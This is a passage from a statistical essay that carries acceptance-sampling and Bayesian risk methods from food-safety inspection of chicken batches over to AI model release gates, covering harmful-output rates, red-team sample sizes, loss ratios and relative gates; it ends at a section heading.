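Ranta and colleagues repeated the calculation for other values of n, c and m. Each cell of the table gives the risk from accepted batches as a fraction of the risk with no rule, followed by the share of batches rejected.

| Carcasses allowed over the limit | n = 5, m = 1,000 | n = 10, m = 1,000 | n = 5, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.20 (9%) | 0.10 (11%) | 0.01 (14%) |
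| c = 1 | 0.42 (5%) | 0.22 (8%) | 0.06 (12%) |
| c = 2 | 0.61 (3%) | 0.34 (6%) | 0.14 (10%) |
| c = 3 | 0.78 (1%) | 0.45 (5%) | 0.30 (7%) |
| c = 4 | 0.92 (0%) | 0.56 (3%) | 0.58 (4%) |

The main rule rejects 5% of the batches and leaves 42% of the risk. If the inspector tolerates no carcasses over the limit, the remaining risk falls to 20%, but 9% of the batches are rejected. Lowering the limit to 100 as well reduces the risk to 1% and rejects 14% of the batches, which is nearly every contaminated batch. As the rules get stricter, each additional rejected batch removes less risk on average. The first 5% of batches rejected remove 58 percentage points of risk, while the last 5% remove 19.

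Plans that reject about the same share of batches leave about the same risk, whatever their n, c and m. Testing ten carcasses and allowing three over the limit gives a relative risk of 0.45 and rejects 5% of batches, which is no better than the main rule with five carcasses. All these plans roughly rank batches by contamination, and they differ mainly in the share they reject. Choosing between them therefore largely means deciding how much meat to give up for a given reduction in illness. Ranta and colleagues add that where the absolute risk is already low, even a large relative reduction may prevent few illnesses.

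Nauta found that very small samples did almost as well as larger ones. In one set of calculations for Sweden, testing two carcasses against a limit of 100 rejected 5.6% of batches and left 20% of the risk. Testing ten against a limit of 400 rejected 5.1% and also left 20%. Testing one against a limit of 100 rejected 4.1% and left 32%. This result, which Nauta called somewhat counterintuitive, makes sense if the carcasses in a flock are similar, because one is then a good guide to the rest. The calculation assumed that only 30% of the variance lay within flocks. Ranta and colleagues later estimated 55%, which would make a single carcass a poorer guide.

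### Three measures of remaining risk

The figure of 0.40 is the relative posterior risk, the posterior risk given that a batch passed divided by the posterior risk with no criterion applied:

RPR = P(ill | passed, data) / P(ill | data)

Each probability is a single number, already averaged over everything uncertain. The figures in the table are averages of a slightly different quantity, the parametric relative risk. Writing θ for one complete set of values of q, α, μ, σ_b and σ_w, it is:

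RR(θ) = P(ill | passed, θ) / P(ill | θ)

RR is the ratio an analyst would calculate if a given value of θ were true. Since θ is uncertain, RR has a distribution, and the analyst can report an interval as well as an average. The simulation is much slower, because the computer has to simulate many batches and servings for every plausible θ. For the main rule, RR averaged 0.42, close to the RPR of 0.40.

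Nauta, Sanaa and Havelaar had earlier introduced the minimum relative residual risk and applied it to 25 European countries:

MRRR(θ) = P(ill and passed | θ) / P(ill | θ) = RR(θ) × P(passed | θ)

The MRRR compares all illness from accepted batches with all illness before the rule, and assumes that rejected meat causes none, for example because the producer heats it. Since 95% of Swedish batches pass, it came to 0.39, almost the same as the other two measures. The MRRR and the RR can differ widely under other rules. If a producer rejected half of all batches by tossing a coin, the RR would be 1 because the accepted meat would be as risky as before, but the MRRR would be 0.5 because only half as much raw meat would reach the public.

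The relevant figure depends on what people eat in place of the rejected chicken. If shops replace it with chicken from batches that passed, the coin-tossing producer's customers are no safer. Nauta's 2013 report acknowledged that the 2012 paper had misstated its assumption about replacement, and gave a version of the MRRR for the case where rejected batches are replaced. This version divides the MRRR by the share of batches accepted, which gives RR again.

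The remaining risk also depends on how producers treat rejected meat. For flocks like Hansson and colleagues' 20, and assuming that 14% of all flocks are contaminated, Nauta calculated that the main rule would leave 19% of the risk if producers killed all the bacteria in failing batches. If they only froze the meat, reducing the bacteria tenfold, 47% would remain.

### Knowing the count as well as the pass

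All three measures use only the fact that the batch passed. The inspector also knows how many defects were in the sample, and under any plan with c above zero, a pass with no defects is much more reassuring than a pass with c defects.

Suppose that 10% of batches have a prevalence of 20% and the rest have no contamination, and that the inspector uses n = 5, c = 1. About 97% of batches pass, and 7.6% of those are bad. But if none of the five items was over the limit, the probability that the batch is bad is only 3.5%. If one item was over, the rule still accepts the batch, even though it is certainly bad, since good batches have no such items.

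*Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) gives formulas that connect these figures. The global risk is the sum, over all acceptable defect counts, of the risk at each count times the probability of that count. Dividing the global risk by the probability of acceptance gives the risk given a pass. The plan from the last section tests 80 items and allows two defects. With a uniform prior, a very large lot and a limit of 1%, the probability that the lot exceeds the limit is 44% after no defects, 81% after one and 95% after two. The uniform prior makes the three counts equally likely, so the risk given a pass is their average, 73%.

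A regulator choosing between rules needs the risk given that a batch passed, and so does a shopper who knows only that the meat is on sale. An inspector or developer who has the actual test result should use the risk given that result.

Danish authorities have gone further by judging batches on estimated risk instead of the number of samples over a limit. In *A risk-based microbiological criterion that uses the relative risk*, Andersen, Nørrung and colleagues describe a criterion in which the analyst estimates the risk of illness from each batch's results and compares it with the average risk in a representative set of baseline data. In Nauta's version, the inspector calculates the risk for each of five samples and rejects the batch if the average exceeds a fixed value, such as 1%.

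The two approaches can give different results for the same batch. If one carcass has 900,000 bacteria per gram and the other four have none, the batch passes the main count rule but fails the 1% risk limit. If two carcasses have 1,100 per gram and the other three have none, the batch fails the count rule but passes the risk limit.

Over many batches, however, Nauta found little difference in efficiency between a count rule and a risk rule. Each had to reject 2.0% of batches to halve the risk in one Swedish data set. The risk rule seemed somewhat less sensitive to uncertainty in the data and the model, but every decision under it requires assumptions about kitchens and infections. An analyst can predict how many batches a count rule will reject without those assumptions.

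### Why batches have to differ

The Swedish results depend on how much prevalence varies between batches. The table shows the effect of spreading the same average prevalence, 2%, differently across the batches. It uses the plan n = 5, c = 0 and assumes that risk is proportional to prevalence.

| Batches | Share rejected | Risk after a pass, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| All have a prevalence of 2% | 9.6% | 1.00 |
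| Half have 1% and half have 3% | 9.5% | 0.97 |
| 10% have 20% and the rest have none | 6.7% | 0.35 |
| 2% have 100% and the rest have none | 2.0% | 0 |

In the third row, bad batches pass 33% of the time and clean ones always pass. The average prevalence among accepted batches is therefore 0.10 × 0.33 × 20% / 0.93, or 0.7%, which is 0.35 times the original 2%. In the top row, the inspector rejects more batches than in any other row, but this doesn't lower the average prevalence among accepted batches, because the rejected batches failed by chance and were no worse than the accepted ones.

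If prevalence varies between batches according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, the average prevalence is a/(a + b) before the test and a/(a + b + n) after n clean items. The relative risk is therefore (a + b)/(a + b + n), and to halve the risk the inspector must test a + b items and find them all clean. A large a + b means that the batches are much alike. With an average prevalence of 2% and a + b = 10, the standard deviation between batches is about 4 percentage points, and five clean items give a relative risk of 0.67. With a + b = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.4 percentage points, and the same test gives a relative risk of 0.995.

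The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that when a process has a constant defect rate, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Suppose a factory's defect rate is always 2%, and an inspector tests 50 items from a lot of 1,000. The other 950 will contain 19 defects on average, whether the inspector found none or five. Mood concluded that in such a case it makes no sense to use the sample to decide whether to inspect the rest.

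Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, defended this result against Allison and Ude, who had taken it to mean that a sample contains no information about its lot. Barnett replied that the sample is part of the lot. With five defects in the sample, the expected total is 24 instead of 19. That information is little help to a buyer who receives only the untested items, and no help to a developer, whose users will see new responses rather than the tested ones.

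Mood's result holds when the rate is fixed, even if the inspector doesn't know it. Suppose all batches from a new factory have the same prevalence, and the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20% and a 90% chance that it is almost zero. When one batch passes with n = 5, c = 0, the relative posterior risk is again about 0.35, because the pass makes it more likely that the factory is a good one. But the parametric relative risk is 1. If the factory is bad, the inspector will reject two thirds of its batches, and the third that reach the shops will be just as contaminated as those rejected. The two measures were close in Sweden because the data had already narrowed down the national parameters, so a pass was mainly evidence about the batch itself.

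Infant formula is a real example of unequal batches. *Simulation Evaluation of Power of Sampling Plans to Detect Cronobacter* (2023) tested Codex Alimentarius' sampling plan on simulated batches with two contamination profiles, one from a batch the manufacturer had recalled and one from an ordinary batch. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Study suggests stratification and increased smaller samples can improve ability to detect*, the prevalence was 42% in the recalled batch and 1% in the ordinary one. The plan detected contamination in the first profile but not reliably in the second. It can therefore keep a heavily contaminated batch off the market, but it does little about low-level contamination common to all batches.

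The same rule can also have very different effects in different countries, as Ricci and colleagues point out for Campylobacter. Norway and Denmark are two extremes in Nauta's calculations for the main rule. In a Norwegian survey, 5% of batches were contaminated, with a typical concentration of only about 9 bacteria per gram. The limit of 1,000 was about four standard deviations above this, so practically no batch would fail and all the risk would remain. In Denmark, 31% of batches were contaminated, concentrations varied much more, and about 10% of batches would fail. The rule would reduce risk by a much larger proportion in Denmark, but Nauta found that places with the highest risk before a rule generally still had the highest risk after it, so a low relative risk does not prove that the accepted batches are safe.

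Even with good data, a simplified description of how batches differ can mislead. Nauta calculated the remaining risk for 32 Icelandic flocks in two ways, once from each flock's own measurements and once from a fitted distribution, assuming the same internal variation for every flock. The main rule left 52% of the risk when the calculation used the flocks' own measurements, but seemed to leave only 39% when it used the fitted distribution.

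### The spread among candidate models

The AI counterpart of a batch is a candidate model that a developer is considering for release. Suppose that 10% of candidates have a harmful-output rate of one in 1,000 and 90% have a rate of one in 100,000. A release gate that requires all 3,000 tested responses to be harmless rejects about 12% of candidates, and the average rate among those that pass is 14% of the average among all candidates. Suppose instead that every candidate has the same rate, equal to the earlier average of about 1.1 in 10,000. The gate then rejects 28% of them, and those that pass are no safer than those that fail.

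The gate that rejects more models is the useless one, so a developer can't judge a gate by how often it rejects. Testing the rejected candidates a second time would be more informative. If all candidates are alike, 72% of the rejected ones would pass a fresh test of 3,000 responses, compared with only about 25% in the unequal case. Hansson and colleagues' repeated samples served the same purpose for chicken, by showing how much of the variation was between flocks and how much was within them.

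Candidate models may differ greatly or only slightly in their rates of harmful output. A mistake in safety training could make one version many times worse than the others, and a test with a modest number of prompts would probably catch it. But developers usually fix obvious faults before the final test, and they may adjust a model until it does well on prompts similar to those in the test. The candidates that reach the test may then have much the same rate, even if that rate is too high. The developer would reject some of them by chance, train replacements with the same rate, and eventually release one that passed.

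A developer with a single model can still learn from a clean test, as the inspector did from the new factory's first batch. If the model might be very bad, the gate may prevent its release. But whether rejecting the model makes the product safer depends on what replaces it, which could be a retrained version or the model already in use. The developer therefore needs to know how much harmful-output rates vary among the models that could be released, and a few earlier models are not enough to show this.

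## From posterior to release decision

After a test, a developer has a posterior over the model's harmful-output rate. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs a rule for which posteriors are good enough. Statisticians have developed several such rules for batches of goods, and most also apply to AI models.

### What corresponds to what

| Food inspection | AI release |
|---|---|
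| Batch | All future responses of one model under stated conditions |
| Item | One response |
| Prevalence | Harmful-output rate |
| Plan with n items and at most c over the limit | Gate with n test responses and at most c harmful ones |
| Dose-response model | The chance and size of the harm that follows a harmful output |
| Rejecting the batch | Holding the model back, retraining it or adding safeguards |

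The stated conditions include the model version, the system prompt, any input and output filters, and the mix of prompts. Changing any of these starts a new batch, as changing the machinery would in a factory.

A single bacterium rarely makes anyone ill, and many harmful outputs likewise lead to no harm, since instructions for making a poison cause harm only if someone follows them. But a determined user can keep asking. At a rate of one in 3,000, a thousand independent attempts would have a 28% chance of producing at least one harmful response. Developers have no established dose-response curve for harmful outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that historical data on rare, severe risks are sparse or missing, so analysts may have to ask experts for estimates.

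Unlike a food batch, a model has no fixed number of outputs, and testing doesn't use it up, so only computing, grading and time limit how many responses a developer can test. But the number of harmful outputs grows with use, so a limit on their rate doesn't limit the total harm.

### Three rules for a single model

Write p for the harmful-output rate. A developer could release the model if:

- **Limit rule:** the posterior probability that p is below a stated limit is high enough.
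- **Expected-loss rule:** the expected harm, which is proportional to the posterior mean of p, is no greater than the expected benefit.
- **Predictive rule:** the probability of no harmful output in the next N uses is high enough.

Suppose again that none of 3,000 test responses was harmful, that the developer started from a uniform prior, and that the public will use the model a million times.

Under the limit rule, the model passes at a limit of 0.001, because there is a 95% probability that its rate of harmful output is below that limit. Under the expected-loss rule, the posterior mean of 1/3,002 implies about 333 harmful outputs in a million uses, and the decision depends on how bad each one is. Under the predictive rule, the probability of a million harmless responses is 3,001/1,003,001, or 0.3%, so the model almost certainly fails.

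These results are consistent because a rate of one in 3,000 is well below the limit but still produces hundreds of harmful outputs in a million uses. The figure of 333 is an average over a wide range, with an even chance of fewer than about 230 harmful outputs and a 5% chance of about 1,000 or more.

The limit rule doesn't account for how far the rate might exceed the limit. Suppose that after a shorter test, another developer is 98% sure that a model never gives harmful responses, but sees a 2% chance that a tenth of its responses are harmful. This model also passes at 95%, but it would be expected to produce 2,000 harmful outputs in a million uses, six times as many.

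The predictive rule does not count harmful outputs after the first. Over a million uses, models with rates of one in 100,000 and one in 100 will both almost certainly produce at least one, although the first will produce about ten and the second about 10,000. The rule makes sense where a single harmful output would be a disaster, but it then requires a very large number of tests. For a 95% chance of a million harmless responses, the developer would need 19 million clean test responses under a uniform prior, and more under the worst-case priors of Salako and Muhammad.

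A shorter horizon makes the predictive rule easier to meet. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues proposed releasing self-driving cars in stages. The amount of use allowed at each stage depends on a conservative lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period, and safe operation raises the bound for the next stage. With a uniform prior, 3,000 clean responses give a 95% chance that the next 157 will be clean. If they are, the next stage can have 166 uses, and each later stage can be about 5% longer. Staging limits the damage from a bad model early on, but it can't make a long clean record likely. It would take about 170 stages to reach one of a million uses, and the chance of getting that far without a harmful output is about 0.02%.

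### Weighing harm against benefit

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* (2025) applies the expected-loss rule to batches. Each item in an accepted batch brings a benefit B, each defective item causes damage D, and each test costs T. If a batch of N items contains M defective ones and the buyer tests n, the buyer's utility is:

- BN − DM − Tn after accepting the batch
- −Tn after rejecting it

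The buyer pays for the tests before deciding, so their cost shouldn't affect the decision. The buyer should accept if the posterior mean prevalence is at or below the break-even rate, B/D.

In one example, the batch has 100,000 items, a defective item causes damage of 10B and a test costs 5B. The break-even defect rate is 10%. The buyer's prior, Beta(1, 9), also has a mean of 10%, so accepting the batch without testing has an expected gain of zero. The best plan tests 175 items and allows 17 defects, which raises the expected gain to about 33,000B. Nearly all of this gain comes from rejecting bad batches. A plan that tests 27 items and allows two defects still achieves at least 90% of the maximum gain, and the paper recommends the smallest sample that reaches that level.

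Sometimes the best plan is not to test. For a batch of only 1,000 items and damage of 100B per defect, testing is worthwhile only if at least 50 earlier items from the same producer were all sound. Otherwise the buyer should reject the batch without testing it, because even a good result would be unlikely to justify the cost of the test.

A slightly too optimistic prior can make it seem best to accept without testing. To guard against this, the paper gives the buyer's prior a weight of 80% and an uninformative prior the other 20%. Suppose the buyer's prior is Beta(1, 200) and 10 of 20 items turn out to be defective. Updating the buyer's prior alone gives a posterior mean of 5%, which is hard to believe when half the sample was defective. With the mixture, almost all the weight shifts to the uninformative prior, and the estimate rises to about 50%.

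According to the paper, the method also suits AI classifiers, with each classification treated as an item. For a language model with 3,000 clean test responses and a uniform prior, release is worthwhile if a harmful output costs, on average, no more than about 3,000 times the benefit of a response. If a response is worth one cent, that limit is about $30. If a harmful output costs $1,000 on average, the break-even rate is one in 100,000, and the developer needs about 100,000 clean test responses to justify release.

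In the paper's tables, larger batches justify larger samples because the same test protects more items. A model that will answer billions of prompts is a very large batch, so a developer should be willing to pay for far more testing than any food inspector could.

### Deriving the threshold from the losses

The limit rule needs a required level of confidence, and 95% is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. In red-team evaluations, people or programs try to provoke harmful responses.

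Kaur compares two hypotheses: the harmful-output rate is either elevated, at pᵤ, or acceptable, at pₛ. The loss ratio L is the cost of releasing a model with the elevated rate divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if:

P(elevated | data) × L ≤ P(acceptable | data)

Dividing both sides by L and by P(acceptable | data) shows that the posterior odds of an elevated rate must be at most 1/L. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the data at the elevated rate divided by their probability at the acceptable rate. The developer should therefore release the model if:

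Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a bad release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or less. The test result must be at least 100 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the elevated one. After n clean responses, Λ is [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ, and solving for n gives the required sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 / (L × prior odds)) / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]

The table shows Kaur's results for even prior odds and an acceptable rate that is half the elevated one. The results apply only if all the responses are harmless and roughly independent. Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

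| Loss ratio | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A test with 3,000 clean responses passed the limit rule at 0.001 but falls well short of the 9,204 in the middle column. Starting from even odds, it leaves an 18% probability that the rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000. This comparison needs more responses because the two rates are hard to tell apart, whereas the uniform prior in the earlier calculation allowed for every rate below the limit. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated rate instead of half, about 5,100 clean responses would be enough.

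The loss ratio has a small effect on the number of responses required. At an elevated rate of one in 1,000, making the loss from a bad release ten times as large adds about 4,600 responses, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number required by ten. Two people who disagree about the losses by a factor of ten may therefore still roughly agree on the size of the test, as long as they agree on the rates.

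The formula multiplies the prior odds by the loss ratio, so the two have the same effect. A developer with prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the model and a loss ratio of 100 can release it without any test. The developer should have to show evidence for those odds, as with the buyer's optimistic prior.

Using the same loss ratio in every column also assumes that rarer harmful outputs do more damage. If every harmful output did the same damage, a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would cause a hundredth of the harm of a model with a rate of one in 100, and the loss ratio should fall in proportion. A developer who uses a loss ratio of 100 for both is assuming that each of the rarer outputs is 100 times as damaging. That may be reasonable if the rarer outputs are instructions for a weapon and the more common ones are insults, but the developer should state this assumption.

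Under Kaur's rule, requiring posterior odds of at most 1/L is the same as requiring a probability of at least L/(L + 1) that the model is acceptable, so each confidence threshold implies a loss ratio. A 95% threshold implies a ratio of 19, and a 99% threshold implies a ratio of about 100. With a uniform prior and a limit of 0.001, a developer needs about 4,600 clean responses to reach 99%.

Many public tests are much smaller than this. Kaur compared eight widely used sets of prompts and questions, and the largest had 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If the elevated rate is one in 100, a clean result on AdvBench is enough for a loss ratio of ten. If it is one in 1,000, a model with that rate would still have a 59% chance of a clean result.

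Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly test at most 100,000 independent prompts. With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, clean results on that many prompts can't justify release if the elevated rate is below about one in 11,000. Kaur concludes that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is an assumption about budgets, and cheaper testing would raise it.

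### When one failure outweighs a clean result

A single harmful response isn't always strong evidence against a model. With one harmful response among n, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₁ = (pᵤ/pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor counts against the model, and the second, which comes from the n − 1 harmless responses, counts in its favour. The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into changes in the odds, again assuming an acceptable rate of half the elevated one.

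| Elevated rate | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times in favour | 6.8 times in favour |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times in favour | 1.8 times in favour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times in favour | 1.5 times against |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times in favour | 1.9 times against |

In the top row, a model with the elevated rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520, so even a single harmful response lowers the odds that the rate is elevated. In the bottom row, a clean result is almost certain at either rate and barely changes those odds, while one harmful response nearly doubles them. A clean result and a single harmful response shift the odds equally, in opposite directions, at a rate of about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. That rate is about one in 750 for 520 prompts, one in 4,300 for 3,000 prompts and one in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.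 For rarer harms, one harmful response shifts the odds more than a clean result does.

In this comparison, one failure can at most double the odds, because the elevated rate is only twice the acceptable one. If it were 100 times the acceptable rate, a failure could multiply the odds by nearly 100. The developer therefore has to state both rates before the test, or someone could choose them afterward to make a harmful response seem as serious or as trivial as they wished.

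Kaur separates this from the question of whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One reproducible example is strong evidence that it can. If the testers' procedure would wrongly report such an example 5% of the time, a positive finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. Clean results provide almost no evidence, because even a capable model would rarely produce the output in response to ordinary test prompts.

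Skilled testers can get much more information from each attempt. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that would provoke harm from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign provokes no harm, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold, because that result has a probability of 10% for a risky model and 90% for an acceptable one. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean responses at an elevated rate of one in 1,000. Three independent campaigns that provoked no harm would lower the odds by a factor of 729, more than enough for a loss ratio of 100.

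But a campaign that provokes harm from 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones hardly distinguishes between them, and five failed campaigns of this kind would lower the odds less than one of the other kind. To use a failed campaign as evidence, a developer must estimate both success rates, for example by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. If the tester builds each of 100 prompts on the last response, the campaign counts as one trial, not 100.

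### Comparing a candidate with the current model

A developer who already has a model in use can compare the candidate with that model instead of with an absolute limit. Under this relative rule, the developer releases the candidate if there is a low enough probability that its rate of harmful output exceeds the current model's by more than a margin δ. This comparison is sensible if people would keep using the current model after the candidate was rejected. With this rule, the developer also does not have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

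Comparing the rates of harmful output of two models usually takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. About 300 responses, none of them harmful, are enough to rule out a rate of one in 100 at a 5% consumer's risk. By Kaur's calculations, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from one in 100 to one in 200 needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

For rare harms, the test may show no difference between the models. If both start from the same prior and each produces 3,000 harmless responses, the probability that the candidate is worse is exactly 50%. Under a uniform prior, that probability rises to about 75% if the candidate produces one harmful response and the current model produces none, and to about 94% if the candidate produces three.

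Repeated comparisons are expensive when each trial is a long task. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) tests AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each task. At $5 to $15 a run, a suite of 50 tasks costs $25,000 to $75,000 each time the developer changes the agent. Bhardwaj allows a third verdict, inconclusive, for tests with too few runs to decide.

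Small losses can also add up from one release to the next. If each new model may have a rate of harmful output up to 10% higher than the last, the rate can grow 2.6-fold in ten releases without any of them breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it by simulating medical software with frequent updates. Accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple policies, such as comparing each update only with the version then in use. Policies that controlled the number or share of bad approvals over the whole series of updates largely prevented this and still approved most improvements.

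Many AI companies assess risk relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be the company's previous model, a competitor's model, human performance or an earlier state of the world. They warn that overall risk can rise unnoticed as companies measure themselves against each other's latest models. A developer can prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed or by also setting an absolute limit on risk.

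### Bayesian gates in practice

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a relative gate that an IT consulting firm uses for retrieval systems, in which a language model answers questions from a company's documents. The gate starts from a uniform prior for each category of question, combines the categories, and calculates the probability that the candidate's pass rate on test cases is more than 3 percentage points below the current version's. If this probability is at least 80%, the gate blocks the candidate. If it is lower but at least 50%, or 40% in a stricter setting, a person reviews the candidate. Missing data or an unusable answer from the grader leads to a review rather than a pass.

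Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of several test sizes, from 20 to 200 cases. They compared the stricter setting with a simple rule that promotes the candidate if its observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the current version's.

| True change in pass rate | Promoted by the simple rule | Promoted by the stricter Bayesian gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29–42% | 22–35% |
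| None | 56–82% | 51–76% |
| 5 points better | 77–99.8% | 72–99.4% |

The gate let fewer bad candidates through but also held back more good ones, mainly because its threshold was stricter. With the threshold at 50%, the gate promoted between 30% and 44% of the worse candidates, about the same as the simple rule or slightly more. When the posterior is roughly symmetrical, a 50% chance of a drop of more than 3 points means that the observed drop is about 3 points, so the two rules are nearly the same.

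By Kaur's formula, a threshold of 40% implies that the loss from a bad release is only 1.5 times the loss from an unnecessary review. Zeloni and colleagues themselves contrast the consultant's time for a review with an incident in a live system, which suggests a much higher ratio and a lower threshold. The margin would also need to be smaller for rare harms, because a margin of 3 percentage points would let a harmful-output rate rise from 0.1% to 3% without counting as a deterioration.

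Jiang and Yang (2026) used the limit rule in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. They tested twelve versions of a controller, software trained to land a simulated aircraft. A landing was safe only if the position, speed, angle and ground contact were all within tolerance. They started with a uniform prior and, after every landing, updated the probability that the controller would land safely at least 95% of the time. They approved the controller if this probability reached 95%, rejected it if the probability fell to 5%, and otherwise continued testing, with a minimum of 30 landings and a maximum of 100.

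Jiang and Yang rejected nine controllers within 32 landings, approved one, and were still undecided about two after 100. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A rule based only on the observed success rate would approve it, but the probability that it met the 95% requirement was 57%. Jiang and Yang report approving the best controller after 74 landings, which doesn't fit their stated rule. Starting from a uniform prior, that rule should approve a controller after 58 landings with no failures or 92 with one.

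A controller with a true success rate of 97% meets the requirement, but this gate has only about a 28% chance of approving it within 100 landings. Jiang and Yang leave the losses from mistaken decisions to future work, yet their 95% threshold already implies a loss ratio of 19. A developer who considers that ratio too high can lower the threshold. Approving more good controllers without approving more bad ones requires allowing more landings.

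### Who sets the limit and the losses

Public authorities set the limits for food. The American aviation regulator likewise limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death from a British nuclear plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

These limits apply to a period of operation, so they account for how much people use the product. Under a similar limit, a language model's permitted rate of harmful outputs per prompt would depend on its traffic. A service with ten million prompts a day would need a rate of at most one in 3.65 billion to expect no more than one harmful output a year.

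AI companies mostly set their own limits, and few of these are rates of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that companies seemed to have no limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. They used capability thresholds instead, which specify the capabilities that make certain safeguards necessary. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found this was still the usual practice.

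xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, was a partial exception. Its safety framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The framework gave no sample size or confidence level for either limit. If a model answered four of 100 restricted questions, its observed rate would be within the first limit, but under a uniform prior there would be a 43% probability that its true rate was not. In the version that took effect in June 2026, the section in which xAI (2026) explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable refers to risk tiers, safety margins and overall judgement, and gives no numerical rate.

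The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to build a safety margin into their limits. Requiring a high posterior probability allows for the uncertainty that comes from a small test. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code's margin must also cover improvements in a model's abilities after the test, testers who fail to bring out what the model can do, and users who get around its safeguards. A larger sample wouldn't reduce any of these uncertainties.

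The expected-loss rule depends on whose losses are counted. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* uses the buyer's benefits and damages, which are quite different for a shop and a customs office. An AI developer earns money from a release, while other people may suffer much of the damage. If the developer bears a tenth of the damage, its break-even rate is ten times what it would be if it bore all the damage. A regulator who gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products has the opposite bias. Publishing the assumed benefits and damages would at least let outsiders see which way a decision is biased.

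The expected-loss rule is hardest to apply when harm could be catastrophic, because the decision then depends on how likely a harmful output is to lead to a disaster, which testing the model's responses cannot measure. Suppose a response is worth one cent and one harmful output in 100 million leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, so that a harmful output costs $10 on average. After 3,000 clean responses, the expected damage is a third of a cent per response, so release pays. If one harmful output in a million led to the disaster, the expected damage would be 33 cents per response and release would be a serious mistake.

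The rule also treats one loss of $1 billion as no worse than a million losses of $1,000, although a society can recover far more easily from the small losses. Ziosi and colleagues note that, according to IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty. One alternative they mention is to test the options against many plausible futures and choose one that does tolerably well in most.

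Defenders of the expected-loss rule can reply that a fixed limit also trades harm against benefit, but less explicitly. Any limit above zero allows some harm, and holding back a useful model deprives people of its benefits. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* argues that people who consider only risks will often end up doing nothing.

The British nuclear limits combine the two approaches. Above the upper limit, no benefit can justify the risk, and between the two limits the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could similarly set a ceiling for catastrophic harm and use the expected-loss rule for ordinary harms. The ceiling would prevent a developer from justifying a small chance of disaster by predicting large profits. But direct testing could not show that a model met a ceiling as low as aviation's, because with a uniform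 prior it would take about three billion clean responses to be 95% sure that a rate is below one in a billion.

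## When test responses are not independent

Every sample size so far, from 300 clean responses to three billion, assumes that responses are independent at any given harmful-output rate. Variation between prompts does not by itself break this assumption, although people often object that it does because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harm. If the developer draws a fresh prompt for every test response, at random from the deployment distribution (the mix of prompts and settings in real use), the binomial formula holds however much the rates differ between prompts.

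Suppose models A and B both have a harmful-output rate of one in 1,000. Model A has a one in 1,000 chance of responding harmfully to any prompt, while Model B always responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others. A randomly drawn prompt is equally likely to produce harm from either model, and one draw has no effect on the next, so each model has a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses in a test with 3,000 fresh prompts.

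Now suppose the developer draws only 300 prompts and samples ten responses to each. Model A still has a 5% chance of a clean result. Model B will pass unless one of its bad prompts is among the 300, so its chance of passing is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. Both tests contain 3,000 responses, but the second is much less likely to catch Model B.

### Exchangeability

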